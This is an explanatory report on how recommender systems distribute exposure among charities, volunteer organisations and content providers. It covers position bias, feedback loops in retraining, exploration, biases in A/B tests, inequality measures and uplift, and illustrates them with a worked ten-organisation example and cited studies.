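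Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, which appeal to a sizeable but specific group that might not find them otherwise. The most popular titles need less help, and the researchers suggest that the least popular may be too niche to target effectively. A regional theatre charity might therefore gain more from personalisation than a village hall.

These are a model's estimates, and most of the researchers work for Netflix. The estimates rely on the assumption that, after controlling for what Netflix knows about a user, the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random. The researchers checked this with an experiment that made some kinds of titles more prominent for randomly chosen users. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

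### Attention falls with rank

A site that shows a list gives every organisation on it some exposure, but people look at the top far more than the bottom, which researchers call *position bias*. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines a position's bias as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure it by tracking users' eyes, or estimate it by swapping items between positions and seeing how responses change. On Netflix, the vast majority of engagement from recommendations comes from the first ten titles in the first ten rows of the home page.

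Suppose the site in the running example lists all ten organisations in order of predicted response. B gets 37% less attention than A under the position weights introduced earlier, although B's response rate is only 4% lower. J gets 29% of A's attention. If responses equal attention multiplied by response rate, A gets 5.4 responses for every one that J gets, although A's response rate is only 1.6 times J's.

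*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) made this argument influential. Search engineers had long followed the probability ranking principle, which recommends sorting items from most to least likely to be relevant. This order benefits users most by a broad range of measures. Singh and Joachims objected that the items may be people or businesses with their own claims to exposure.

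The paper's example is a website that ranks six job applicants for employers. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by score puts all the men first. The men's average score is 0.03 higher, but the position formula gives them an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is about 45% less (the paper's figure is 30%). Showing the women first to half of the employers would equalise exposure between the groups and, by the same formula, reduce employers' total benefit by only about 0.6%.

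Singh and Joachims generalised this idea with a method that chooses the probability of each item appearing in each position. The method maximises the benefit to users while meeting a fairness rule, such as exposure in proportion to relevance. The site then shows different orders to different users.

However, exposure cannot always be strictly proportional to relevance. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* considers a search in which one item is fully relevant and the others are barely relevant. In a list of ten where the relevant item scores 1 and the others score 0.01, the relevant item should get 100 times as much exposure as each of the others. But the top position gets only about 3.5 times as much attention as the tenth, so the weak items receive more than their share in any order.

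Later research has expanded from single lists to whole platforms. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review, describes many studies that treat exposure as a limited resource to distribute fairly among providers. It also warns that a small difference in estimated relevance can produce a large difference in attention, which makes errors in the estimates more serious.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li and Hong, 2026) divides current fairness methods into those that change how the model learns and those that reorder its lists. The first kind needs retraining, which takes a lot of computation, whenever the fairness target changes, and the second usually has a fixed target. Li and Hong's method leaves the trained model alone and adds a small learned correction to each score. On three public datasets it made exposure considerably fairer with little loss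 of accuracy. These tests used past data, so they cannot show how users would respond to the new lists.

### Retraining on the site's own choices

So far the predictions have been fixed. In practice, a site regularly retrains its model on new responses. This should correct mistakes, but the site observes responses only on the edges it recommends.

Suppose that J's predicted response rate is 3.2% but its true rate is 6%. A site that always recommends the organisation with the highest score gives A another 1,000 recommendations and gets about 50 responses. J gets no recommendations, so its estimate stays at 3.2% and A ranks first again the following week. Recommending J instead would have produced 60 responses. The site therefore loses 10 responses per 1,000 recommendations for as long as it follows this policy, and it cannot see the loss in its data.

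Retraining tends to correct overestimates at the top of the list but leaves underestimates further down in place. If A's true rate were only 4%, its estimate would soon fall, because the site tries A 1,000 times a week, and B would take its place. J could still benefit if the site found that the other nine organisations all had true rates below 3.2%, or if the model learned something about J from similar organisations.

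Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback loop at Pinterest, where over half a billion users find and save images, in *PinEqualizer*. Pinterest's ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for new content and too much for old content, partly because the training data contained few examples of new content. Low predictions led to less exposure, which left even fewer examples for the next round of training. The engineers found that giving more weight to the few examples they had was not enough.

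Pinterest narrows its content in several stages, and an item can drop out at any of them. Its engineers found that, in the suggestions shown beside an image, new content passed the early stages about as often as existing content, but the final ranking put most of it below the cut-off. In search, the system lost new content earlier, when it collected candidates, even though a check on a sample of searches showed that relevant new content existed. Because so few new items reached the final ranking in search, improving that ranking would have done little good.

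### Luck and popularity in Music Lab

Users can create a similar loop if they prefer what others have already chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them young people in the United States, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

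The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 people and started with no downloads. Since the songs were the same and the participants were alike, comparing the worlds shows how far success depended on chance and imitation.

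Salganik and Watts (2009) report two experiments in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. In the first, the songs appeared in a random order for each participant, and participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second, the site sorted the songs by downloads, with the most popular at the top, and the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

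Downloads became more unequal as a result. The Gini coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, compared with 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group. This process, in which early success brings further success, is called *cumulative advantage*.

It also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity figures so that unpopular songs looked popular, and for most songs the false popularity gradually became real.

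Music Lab sorted songs by raw download counts and made no predictions, so it is only a partial model of a recommender. Donors choosing a charity may also follow the crowd less than teenagers choosing a song, or more if they take popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that sorting by past success increases inequality beyond what differences in quality would produce. In simulations of Kiva, naive recommendation also raised inequality.

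Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with an older and more international group of 2,930 people. Inequality was similar, but success was more predictable. They suspect this was because each participant listened to twice as many songs, which gave every song a reasonable number of listens and kept good songs from going unnoticed.

### What a trial costs

A recommender can give unknown recipients a similar chance through *exploration*, which means recommending uncertain edges to learn their true response rates. The site in the running example could give J a trial of 100 recommendations. If J's true rate is 3.2%, the site loses 100 × (5.0% − 3.2%) = 1.8 expected responses during the trial. If the rate is 6%, the site gains one expected response during the trial and 10 more for every 1,000 recommendations it gives J afterwards.

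But 100 recommendations are too few to reliably tell a response rate of 3.2% from one of 6%. They would produce an average of 3.2 responses at the lower rate and 6 at the higher, a difference that chance can hide. Suppose the site concludes that J's rate is 6% if J gets five or more responses. It would be wrong 22% of the time if the rate were 3.2%, and 28% of the time if it were 6%. Reducing both error rates to 5% would take about 600 recommendations, and the site would lose about 11 responses by making them if the original prediction was right.

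Shrinkage makes a short trial even less likely to help J, because J's estimate could still be below A's 5.0% after six responses in 100 recommendations.

Even the longer trial is a good bet for a single organisation. Switching from A to an organisation with a 6% rate would bring in roughly 500 extra responses over a year, so risking 11 responses is worthwhile if the site thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that J's rate is that high.

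Showing J in a list beside A might reduce the engagement lost during the trial, since users who don't want J can still choose A. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026) analyses whether online shops should pair a new product with strong existing ones. Doing so brings in more revenue during the trial, but it also draws buyers away from the new product, so the shop takes longer to learn how good it is.

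The result also depends on who sees the recommendation. In Music Lab's second experiment, whose participants were mostly teenagers, the acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds. In the third experiment, whose participants were older, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. A charity that needs volunteers on weekday mornings could likewise fail a trial with office workers and do well with retired people. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about distance, noting that a venue gains nothing from recommendations to people who cannot get there.

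### Thousands of small recipients

Trials take far longer when a site has thousands of organisations to try. Suppose it lists 5,000 small charities, each with a predicted response of 3.2%. Trying each one with 100 recommendations would use up the site's entire budget for nearly ten years. If the predictions were right, the site would lose 9,000 responses. The more reliable trial of 600 recommendations each would take more than 50 years.

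The benefit of exploration does not grow in proportion to the amount of exploration. If a site gives every recommendation to the highest-scoring charity, finding a second charity with a 6% rate adds nothing to the total. A site that cares only about efficiency should stop exploring once it is unlikely to find a charity much better than the best so far, and the other charities then go back to having no exposure. Exploration can correct a wrong prediction, but it does not by itself spread recommendations among charities. It does more for equity where predictions are personalised, because different charities can then rank highest for different users.

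Sites can explore with fewer poor recommendations by ending trials early when a recipient does badly. One common method, *Thompson sampling*, uses each recipient's record to estimate a range of plausible response rates. For each recommendation, the site draws a rate at random from every recipient's range and picks the recipient with the highest draw. A recipient with a short record has a wide range, so it occasionally gets the highest draw. Its range narrows as responses come in, and the site then recommends it more or less often depending on how it did.

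Another method, the *upper confidence bound*, adds a bonus to uncertain estimates. Pinterest uses a simple version,

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta \times \text{impressions}}},$$

where *impressions* is the number of times users have seen the item, α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. Suppose that α is 3 percentage points, β is 0.01, and A has such a long record that its bonus is close to zero. J starts with a score of 6.2% and beats A. If its estimate stays at 3.2%, its score falls below 5.0% after about 180 recommendations and the trial ends. A smaller α would end it sooner, perhaps before J had a fair chance.

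Even so, very large platforms have to choose what to explore. Pinterest concluded that exploring all its new content was infeasible, so it selects the most promising items. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a video platform that receives more than 4 million uploads a day. Its system picks 200 suitable users for each new video, which comes to at least 800 million user-video pairs a day. Few charity sites have the traffic to do anything similar.

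This selection can bring back the original problem. Pinterest's model predicts which new items are promising partly from information outside the platform, such as merchants' sales records, and the engineers found that building on top sellers and popular merchants was very effective. A product that is new to Pinterest can therefore already have a strong record. A small charity with little outside traffic has no such record, so a site that chose its trials the same way would probably pass it over again.

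### What happened when platforms explored more

Pinterest's changes nevertheless had a large effect on exposure. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that impressions of new content rose by 350% after the company began introducing the system in 2024. The number of successful content providers, meaning those whose share of engagement exceeded a set threshold, grew by 99% between 2024 and 2025. Other changes at Pinterest may have contributed to this growth, since the figure compares two years rather than randomly assigned groups. It also counts only providers above the threshold, so it does not measure how many got no exposure at all.

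To find out whether users benefited, Pinterest withheld content created after a certain date from one group of users. It removed an equal amount of content at random for the other group, so that both had the same amount to choose from. Access to new content increased the number of successful visits, and this gain grew between 2024 and 2025, by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. The engineers found that the long-term benefits of exploration for keeping users outweighed some short-term drawbacks.

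Google's experiment with new videos suggests that better targeting can make exploration more efficient. Wang and colleagues added a filter that stops the system from showing a new video to a user who seems much less likely to enjoy it than its average viewer. In the live test, the system made 20% fewer exploratory recommendations, yet the number of videos it could then recommend more widely rose by 10%, and user satisfaction improved. The filter needs a reasonable estimate of a video's average appeal, and the researchers note that this estimate changes quickly over the first few hundred impressions.

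*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) studies an Asian app store with 100 million users, where apps bid for a sponsored place at the top of the search results. The store ranks apps by their bid multiplied by the estimated chance that a user installs them. The paper uses the store's data to simulate what would happen if the store started with more or less optimistic estimates for new apps.

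Efficiency, which here means the total value of installs to advertisers, was highest when the store assumed that 0.2% of users would install a new app, above the median new app's true rate of 0.13%. Some optimism helped the store discover good newcomers, but efficiency fell steadily as the assumed rate rose above 0.2%. Learning such low rates is also slow, since it would take about 12,000 impressions to distinguish a rate of 0.13% from one twice as high with a 5% risk of error either way.

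The store would earn the most revenue by assuming a rate of 10% for new apps, far above what they achieve. It would earn about 32% more than under the most efficient assumption. The winner's price depends on the runner-up's score, so inflating a newcomer's score makes an established app pay more to stay on top. The newcomer may come second and get no exposure from the auction, even though the platform appears to treat it generously.

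Another proposal, from *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), is to guarantee every new creator a testing period soon after they join, with a one-time payment to those who pass a published threshold. This is meant to give creators a reason to put effort into their work before they have an audience. The same guarantee might encourage a small charity to improve its page, but the charity would need enough recommendations during the test for the result to be reliable.

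Such policies are difficult to test. If a platform promotes only some of its new creators, they take viewers from the creators in the comparison group, and the policy looks more effective than it would be if it applied to everyone. Platforms can avoid this by dividing creators and viewers into groups, so that each viewer sees only the creators in their own group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this separation alone on a large short-video platform. They kept the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. The time viewers spent on new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%, a change as large as the effects such experiments typically try to detect.

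## Why averages and A/B tests do not show who is left out

Suppose the site in the running example switches from an equal split to giving all its recommendations to organisation A. Responses per recommendation rise from 4.1% to 5.0%, and mean weekly responses per organisation rise from 4.1 to 5.0. The median falls from 4.1 to 0. A manager who saw only the rates and the mean would think that organisations were getting 22% more responses, although nine out of ten now get none.

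The mean gives no warning because it is just the total divided by the number of organisations.

### How organisations drop out of reports

Some averages count busy organisations more than quiet ones. For example, a site might ask organisations to rate it after every sign-up. Under the new policy, all the ratings would come from A, because the other nine organisations would get no sign-ups.

Other reports omit organisations without responses because analysts build the reports from the log of responses. Such a report would list only A, and the number of responses per listed organisation would rise from 4.1 to 50. To avoid this, the analyst has to start from a register of every eligible organisation and record zero for those without responses. The register should also keep organisations that have recently left. Otherwise, the share of unserved organisations falls whenever one of them leaves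 the site.

Researchers also drop or merge small providers when preparing their data. In a study of exposure measures discussed below, Li and colleagues removed items with fewer than five interactions, then merged all providers that had fewer than ten items left. In their data from BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, this merged 614 breweries into one provider. They acknowledge that merging may conceal disparities among small providers.

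An audit can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them. A site may know which charities are rural, but it probably doesn't record whether they have anyone free to answer messages. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at LinkedIn, a professional networking site, where members' gains from a new feature often depended on how well connected they were. Connectedness is not a legally protected category, so a standard fairness audit would not check it, and the paper asks how many more such categories everyone may be overlooking.

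A site cannot rely on complaints either. An organisation with no sign-ups cannot see that the site recommended others instead, so it may conclude that nobody is interested. Sekara, Dotu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and mitigating bias in algorithms used to disseminate information*, cite a more serious case from campaigns that distribute medicine to whole populations. Some people went untreated because they never heard about the campaign, even though there was enough medicine. People who don't know about a campaign have no reason to complain to its organisers.

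### What a test on users measures

Before changing its policy, a site usually runs an A/B test. It randomly divides users between the current policy (the control arm) and the new one (the treatment arm), then compares their responses. In the running example, a 50/50 test would look like this:

| Expected weekly figures | Control arm: equal split | Treatment arm: all to A | Whole site during the test | After full launch |
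|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of A | 50 | 500 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations of J | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Responses for J | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Responses for all organisations | 20.5 | 25 | 45.5 | 50 |

The test correctly estimates the effect on users, whose response rate is 4.1% in one arm and 5.0% in the other. But no organisation is fully subject to the new policy during the test. J still gets 50 recommendations and 1.6 expected responses from the control arm, so it becomes unserved only at full launch. If 5% of users were in the treatment arm, J would lose only 5 of its 100 recommendations.

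An analyst could spot the problem by counting the organisations that each arm recommends, which would be ten in the control arm and one in the treatment arm. Any site can easily do this, but it works so well here only because the predictions are fixed. If the site retrains its model during the test, the arms affect each other through the data they share.

Suppose again that J's true response rate is 6% and its predicted rate is 3.2%. In 12 weeks, the control arm would give J 600 recommendations, about as many as a reliable trial needs. The treatment arm's model would learn from those responses too, and would switch from A to J. After a full launch, there would be no control arm to collect that data, so J would continue to get no recommendations. The test would therefore make the new policy look better at finding good organisations than it is on its own. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm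 under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this kind of error *symbiosis bias*.

Small tests can also undervalue a policy that spreads recommendations more widely. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that when only a few users have the new system, most of the data and most of what creators do still reflect the old one. A small charity might get one extra sign-up during such a test, too few to improve the system's prediction for it or to persuade it to write a better page. The paper finds that the bias often favours the version with most of the traffic, usually the existing one.

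Running the test for longer does not necessarily help. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulates social networks on which people post more when their friends do. A treated user's extra posts encourage friends in both arms, so this effect cancels out when the site compares the arms. On networks without very popular users, if the influence between friends doubles the effect of a full launch, the test measures only about half of that effect. The difference between the arms settles early, while the effect of a real launch would keep growing. A similar gap could arise when donors give because their friends do.

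LinkedIn added a measure of inequality to its A/B tests and applied it to thousands of them. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no effect on average often helped some members and harmed others. In one case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. A company can therefore routinely check more than the average. But the method mainly compares the people randomised in the test, so on a donation site it would measure inequality among donors and could still miss J.

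The results of an A/B test also depend on who is in it. Saint-Jacques and colleagues imagine a feature for moderately and highly active members that helps only the moderately active ones. Inequality falls within the test but probably rises across the site, because inactive members fall further behind. The researchers therefore add the excluded members back before estimating the effect on the whole site.

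### Dividing organisations as well as users

If a test randomises only organisations, the promoted ones take users from the comparison group. Say ten organisations get 100 recommendations each, and a ranking boost for five of them raises those five to 120 each and cuts the others to 80. The boost would appear to add 40 recommendations per organisation, but none would gain if all ten had it.

If an A/B test let 5% of users explore a short-video platform's entire catalogue, they would hardly change how many videos found an audience. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google avoided this problem by dividing both users and videos into separate arms, each with the same share of both, such as 5% of users and 5% of videos.

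In the running example, the site could put organisations A, C, E, G and I in the control arm and the other five in the treatment arm, with 500 users in each arm. An equal split would serve all five organisations in the control arm. In the treatment arm, B would get all 500 recommendations and the other four would get none. The test would now show the exclusion before launch but still understate it, because four out of five organisations in the treatment arm would get no exposure, compared with nine out of ten after launch.

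Su and colleagues used this design to test reserving some positions for new and little-watched videos. They counted only the positive responses that videos received after their promotion ended, so that the promotion itself would not inflate the result. In the treatment arm, 119% more videos received over 100 positive responses within seven days, and 48% more received over 10,000 within three months.

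Dividing a catalogue leaves users with fewer good options. Shen and colleagues, whose experiments at Snap appeared earlier, estimate how large each arm must be to limit the resulting loss of engagement. Keeping the loss within 10% would require 21% to 38% of creators and viewers in each arm, depending on the measure of engagement. Keeping the loss in completed videos within 5% would require more than half in each arm, which is impossible with two arms. Because both arms suffer the loss, it largely cancels out when the site compares them, but the test measures how the policy works with a smaller catalogue than it will have after launch.

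These tests can also harm recipients. In test arms with 10% of creators and 10% of viewers, creators received 32% less viewing time on new content and posted 2.4% less than similar creators whose work could reach 70% of viewers. A charity site that ran many such tests might discourage the small organisations it was trying to help.

Shen and colleagues suggest alternatives for when the loss is too large. A site can randomise whole clusters that interact little. Cities would be natural clusters for food banks, since volunteers rarely travel to another city. A site can also switch all its users back and forth between policies. This avoids splitting the catalogue, but it requires conditions to stay similar over time, which is unlikely for donations in December.

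Sometimes only part of the catalogue can receive a treatment. A donation site might boost only charities whose details it has verified, which would take exposure from the rest. Tan, Bayati and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility*, estimate how a full launch would affect both eligible and ineligible recipients. In one of their two field experiments, correcting for interference reversed the sign of the main metric used to decide whether to launch. Their method assumes that the treatment does not change which units on the two sides interact, which is a strong assumption for a recommender because recommendations are meant to change those interactions.

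### Randomising edges

A site could also randomise individual edges, so that the new policy applies to only some pairings of users and organisations. About half of each organisation's edges, including J's, would then be under the new policy, so the site could not compare an organisation with all its edges under the policy to one with none.

In *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*, Kuriksha and Hung (2026) propose a way around this for settings such as messaging apps, where a feature affects the connection between two people. They assign each person to a treatment or control arm. If two connected people are in the same arm, their connection gets that arm's version, and if they are in different arms, the version can be chosen at random. When everyone is in the test, people in the treatment arm have the new feature on 75% of their connections on average, and people in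 the control arm have it on 25%. This gap is half the change a full launch would make, so doubling the difference in outcomes between the arms gives the estimated effect of a full launch.

This method works if outcomes change in proportion to the share of treated connections. J's expected responses might fall steadily from 3.2 to 0 as the new policy spreads. But whether J has any exposure does not change steadily. J would still get 25 recommendations with 75% of its connections under the new policy, and none at 100%, so an analyst who extrapolated from the test would wrongly conclude that J would still be served after launch. The method also requires that treating one person's connections does not affect anybody else, which is false when organisations compete for a fixed number of recommendations.

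### What each measure detects

Even with the right test, the result depends on the measure. The table compares four ways to allocate the 1,000 recommendations in the running example. "Capped" gives A to E 200 each. "Mostly A" gives 600 to A and divides the other 400 equally among B to J. All figures refer to expected weekly responses, except the number of organisations without exposure.

| Measure | All to A | Capped | Mostly A | Equal split |
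|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 46 | 46 | 41 |
| Median | 0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Organisations without exposure | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Generalised entropy, α = 2 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.01 |
| Generalised entropy, α = 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The capped and mostly-A policies have the same total, but the capped policy leaves half of the organisations with no responses. Its median is still higher than the equal split's, because exactly half of the organisations do well. Its Gini coefficient is also better than the mostly-A policy's. The Gini coefficient is useful for detecting concentration, but it can rank policies wrongly when the concern is exclusion, because it gives no special weight to the difference between no responses and a few.

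Coverage, which VolunteerMatch used, and the share of organisations with no recommendations both measure exclusion directly, but a single recommendation can be enough to count an organisation as served. A site can reduce this problem by using several thresholds. Google's *Online Matching* (2023) counted how many different videos passed each of several daily impression thresholds.

The minimum is zero whether a policy excludes one organisation or nine, but it is useful as a target. *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proves that maximising the lowest probability of receiving information limits the gap in access between people, whereas maximising the expected number of people reached does not.

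The *generalised entropy index* lets the analyst choose which inequalities count most. Let *e*ᵥ be the exposure or responses of recipient *v*, *ē* the mean and *M* the number of recipients. For any α other than 0 or 1, the index is

$$\text{GEI}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{M\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_v \left[\left(\frac{e_v}{\bar e}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right].$$

At α = 2, large values dominate, so the index penalises the mostly-A policy for giving A 30 responses. At α = 0, the formula becomes the average of ln(*ē*/*e*ᵥ), which grows without limit as any recipient's *e*ᵥ approaches zero. The two versions therefore rank the fairness of the policies with 46 responses differently.

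LinkedIn uses the related *Atkinson index*, which expresses inequality as a share of the total that someone would give up for an equal distribution. That share depends on a parameter ε for how much the person dislikes inequality:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_v e_v^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\bar e}, \qquad \varepsilon \ne 1.$$

At ε = 0.5, the index is 0.90 when A gets everything. Someone with this preference would consider 5 equally shared responses as good as A's 50. The index is 0.50 for the capped policy and 0.34 for the mostly-A policy, so it ranks them in the opposite order from the Gini coefficient.

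Generalised entropy divides exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose A to E are urban and F to J rural. With α = 2, giving everything to A produces a total of 4.50, with 0.50 from the gap between urban and rural organisations and 4.00 from inequality among the urban ones. The capped policy leaves almost no inequality within the groups, but the gap between them is still 0.50, so comparing only the groups would make the two policies look equally unfair.

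None of these figures reflects need. Analysts can include it by dividing each recipient's exposure by a target, such as a need score, before calculating the index. An index of zero then means that every recipient has the same exposure relative to its target.

### How often the measures disagree

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They applied eight fairness methods to two recommenders, using past data on video games sold on Amazon, games played on Steam and beers reviewed on BeerAdvocate. They tuned each method to keep about 90% of the original recommender's accuracy, so that no method could look fairer by sacrificing more accuracy.

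The measures usually agreed on the broad picture, with important exceptions. On the Amazon data, one method reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.92 to 0.89, which means exposure became more equal overall, but generalised entropy at α = 0 rose from 9.5 to 13.2, which means it became worse for the providers with the least. On BeerAdvocate, with one of the recommenders, the method FairRec ranked first at α = 0, while ElasticRank ranked first at α = 2.

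On Steam, one recommender left 23 of 42 providers out of every user's top 20. A fairness method called FOCF left out none, while ElasticRank left out 10. Yet ElasticRank had the better average Gini coefficient, 0.67 compared with 0.74 for FOCF. The counts come from a single run and the Gini coefficients are averages of five, but the contrast is large enough to show why a site should also report how many providers get no exposure.

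Generalised entropy at α = 0 is a poor substitute for that count. To avoid infinite values, Li and colleagues add a tiny amount to every provider's exposure. Raising that amount from a trillionth to a millionth of the mean cut the original recommender's score on Steam from 15.4 to 7.9, although no provider's real exposure had changed. The same change also reversed the ranking of two fairness methods.

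How much inequality appears between groups depends on how the analyst defines the groups. When Li and colleagues grouped providers by the size of their catalogue, most inequality was usually within groups. When they grouped the same providers by how many interactions each item had, differences between groups often accounted for much more of the inequality, especially on Steam. A site that publishes results for only one grouping could therefore miss the main problem, or choose the grouping that looks best.

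### People whom outreach rarely reaches

Sekara and colleagues avoid needing group labels by comparing each person's outcome with what they would get under a random policy. They study campaigns that give information to a few chosen people, who pass it on to their friends. The researchers simulated four common ways of choosing these people to maximise the total number reached, starting with 1% of the people in each network. They considered a person *vulnerable* if the information reached them less often than it would have from randomly chosen starting points.

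In artificial networks, 47% of people were worse off under all four methods and 43% were better off under all four. Switching between methods would therefore have helped few of the people who were worse off. In ten real networks, including email contacts and Facebook friendships, up to 70% of people received information less often than under random selection. People with few connections or at the edge of the network tended to be worse off. A model given only a person's position in the network could predict with 97% accuracy whether they would always be better off or always be worse off.

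The researchers then searched for starting points that reached many people while leaving fewer vulnerable. Starting points that reached 1% fewer people left about 2% fewer vulnerable in a network of political blogs and 24% fewer in the Facebook network. In networks of scientific collaborators, the standard methods were not the best at maximising reach, so some other starting points reached more people and also left fewer vulnerable.

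These results come from simulations in which each contact has a fixed chance of passing the information on, and the method needs a map of the whole network. People can also be worse off than under random selection without being out of reach. Still, the comparison is easy to adapt to a donation site, where the random policy picks one of the organisations available to each user at random. Under the mostly-A policy, J gets 44 recommendations instead of the 100 it could expect under random selection. Counting only the organisations that get zero recommendations would not show this loss.

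### The figures an auditor needs

An auditor should ask for a table with one row for every eligible recipient, including those with no activity and those that left during the period. Each row needs the recipient's actual exposure, its responses and the exposure it would get under random recommendation. Four figures from this table are enough to detect most of the problems above:

| Figure | All to A | Capped | Mostly A | Equal split |
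|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected responses | 50 | 46 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of recipients with no exposure | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Share with no expected responses | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Share with less than half their exposure under random recommendation | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0% |

In real data, the share of organisations with no responses is meaningful only if it is measured over a long enough period. Even with an equal split, at least one of the ten organisations would get no responses in about one week out of six by chance. Over four weeks, this would almost never happen. A site with less traffic per organisation would need several months of data.

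The auditor should ask for the same figures before a new policy launches and again after the site has retrained its model on the results. If the site ran a test that divided organisations as well as users, it can supply the figures for each arm before launch. A site that knows its recipients' needs or groups can add that information, but it can count the recipients that get nothing without it.

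## When predicted response is a poor guide to benefit

So far, every response has counted as a gain for the recipient. But a donor who responds to a recommendation might have given anyway, and a charity with plenty of volunteers gains little from one more. A better measure of the benefit of recommending recipient *v* to user *u* is

$$\big[P(\text{response} \mid \text{recommended}) - P(\text{response} \mid \text{not recommended})\big] \times \text{value of a response to } v.$$

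The difference in brackets is the *uplift*. Predicted response covers only the first of the two probabilities, so a site that ranks by it ignores what users would do without the recommendation. It also ignores how much the recipient can do with the users' help.

### Donors who would have come anyway

Suppose a donation site has 1,000 users a week and can recommend one of two charities to all of them.

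| Expected donors per 1,000 users | Famous charity | Small charity |
|---|---|---|
| If the site recommends it | 50 | 32 |
| If the site does not | 46 | 2 |
| Uplift | 4 | 30 |

A site that maximises predicted response recommends the famous charity, because 50 is more than 32. But 46 of those 50 donors would have given without the recommendation. If the site recommends the small charity instead, the two charities together get 46 + 32 = 78 donations, compared with 50 + 2 = 52. The site's own log would record 18 fewer donations, although the total would be 26 higher.

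These totals assume that the small charity doesn't take donors from the famous one. If 26 of its 30 new donors would otherwise have given to the famous charity, the two choices produce the same total. Donors who set aside a fixed amount for giving probably switch to some extent. The Giving Compass experiment cannot show how much, because every donor in it had received $50 to give away.

Well-known recipients don't always have the lowest uplift. At Netflix, a recommendation roughly tripled the chance that an average user would watch a title. If recommendations also tripled the chance that a user would choose a charity, one that 1% of users would choose unprompted would gain two percentage points, while one that 0.1% would choose would gain only 0.2. Ranking by uplift would then favour the better-known charity, just as ranking by response does. The famous charity in the table has a low uplift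 because its supporters are almost as likely to choose it without a recommendation.

To measure uplift, a site has to withhold the recommendation from some randomly chosen users and compare the two groups, because its log only records responses to recommendations it made. It also needs to count donations through other routes, such as the charity's own website, or it will credit the recommendation with donations that users would otherwise have made elsewhere. To have an 80% chance of detecting the small charity's uplift at the usual 5% significance level, the site would need about 300 users in each group. The famous charity's uplift is so small that the site would need about 45,000 in each group to detect it.

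### When an organisation can use only eight volunteers

Even a response that the site caused may be of little use, for example when a volunteer post is already over-subscribed. Suppose that each organisation in the running example can use only eight volunteers a week. The table shows the policies from the previous section under this limit, and adds a policy that stops recommending an organisation once it has eight sign-ups.

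| Policy | Expected sign-ups | Useful sign-ups | Organisations with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 50 | 8 | 9 |
| Mostly A | 46 | 24 | 0 |
| Capped at 200 recommendations each | 46 | 40 | 5 |
| Equal split | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Stop at eight sign-ups each | 45 | 45 | 4 |

The last policy is the best under this limit. The site recommends A until it has eight volunteers, which takes 160 recommendations on average, and then moves to B. Filling A to E takes about 873 recommendations. The remaining 127 bring F about five volunteers, and G, H, I and J get nothing.

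Part of the apparent trade-off between efficiency and equity therefore came from counting all sign-ups instead of only useful ones. The equal split produces 9 fewer sign-ups than the 50 the site could have had, but five times as many useful sign-ups as giving everything to A. Some of the trade-off remains, because the equal split still produces about four fewer useful sign-ups than the best policy.

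How much remains depends on how scarce volunteers are. If each organisation could use only four, the site could fill all ten organisations with about 995 recommendations, so the most efficient policy would leave none out. If each could use 20, A and B would take more than 800 recommendations between them, C would get the rest, and the other seven would get none.

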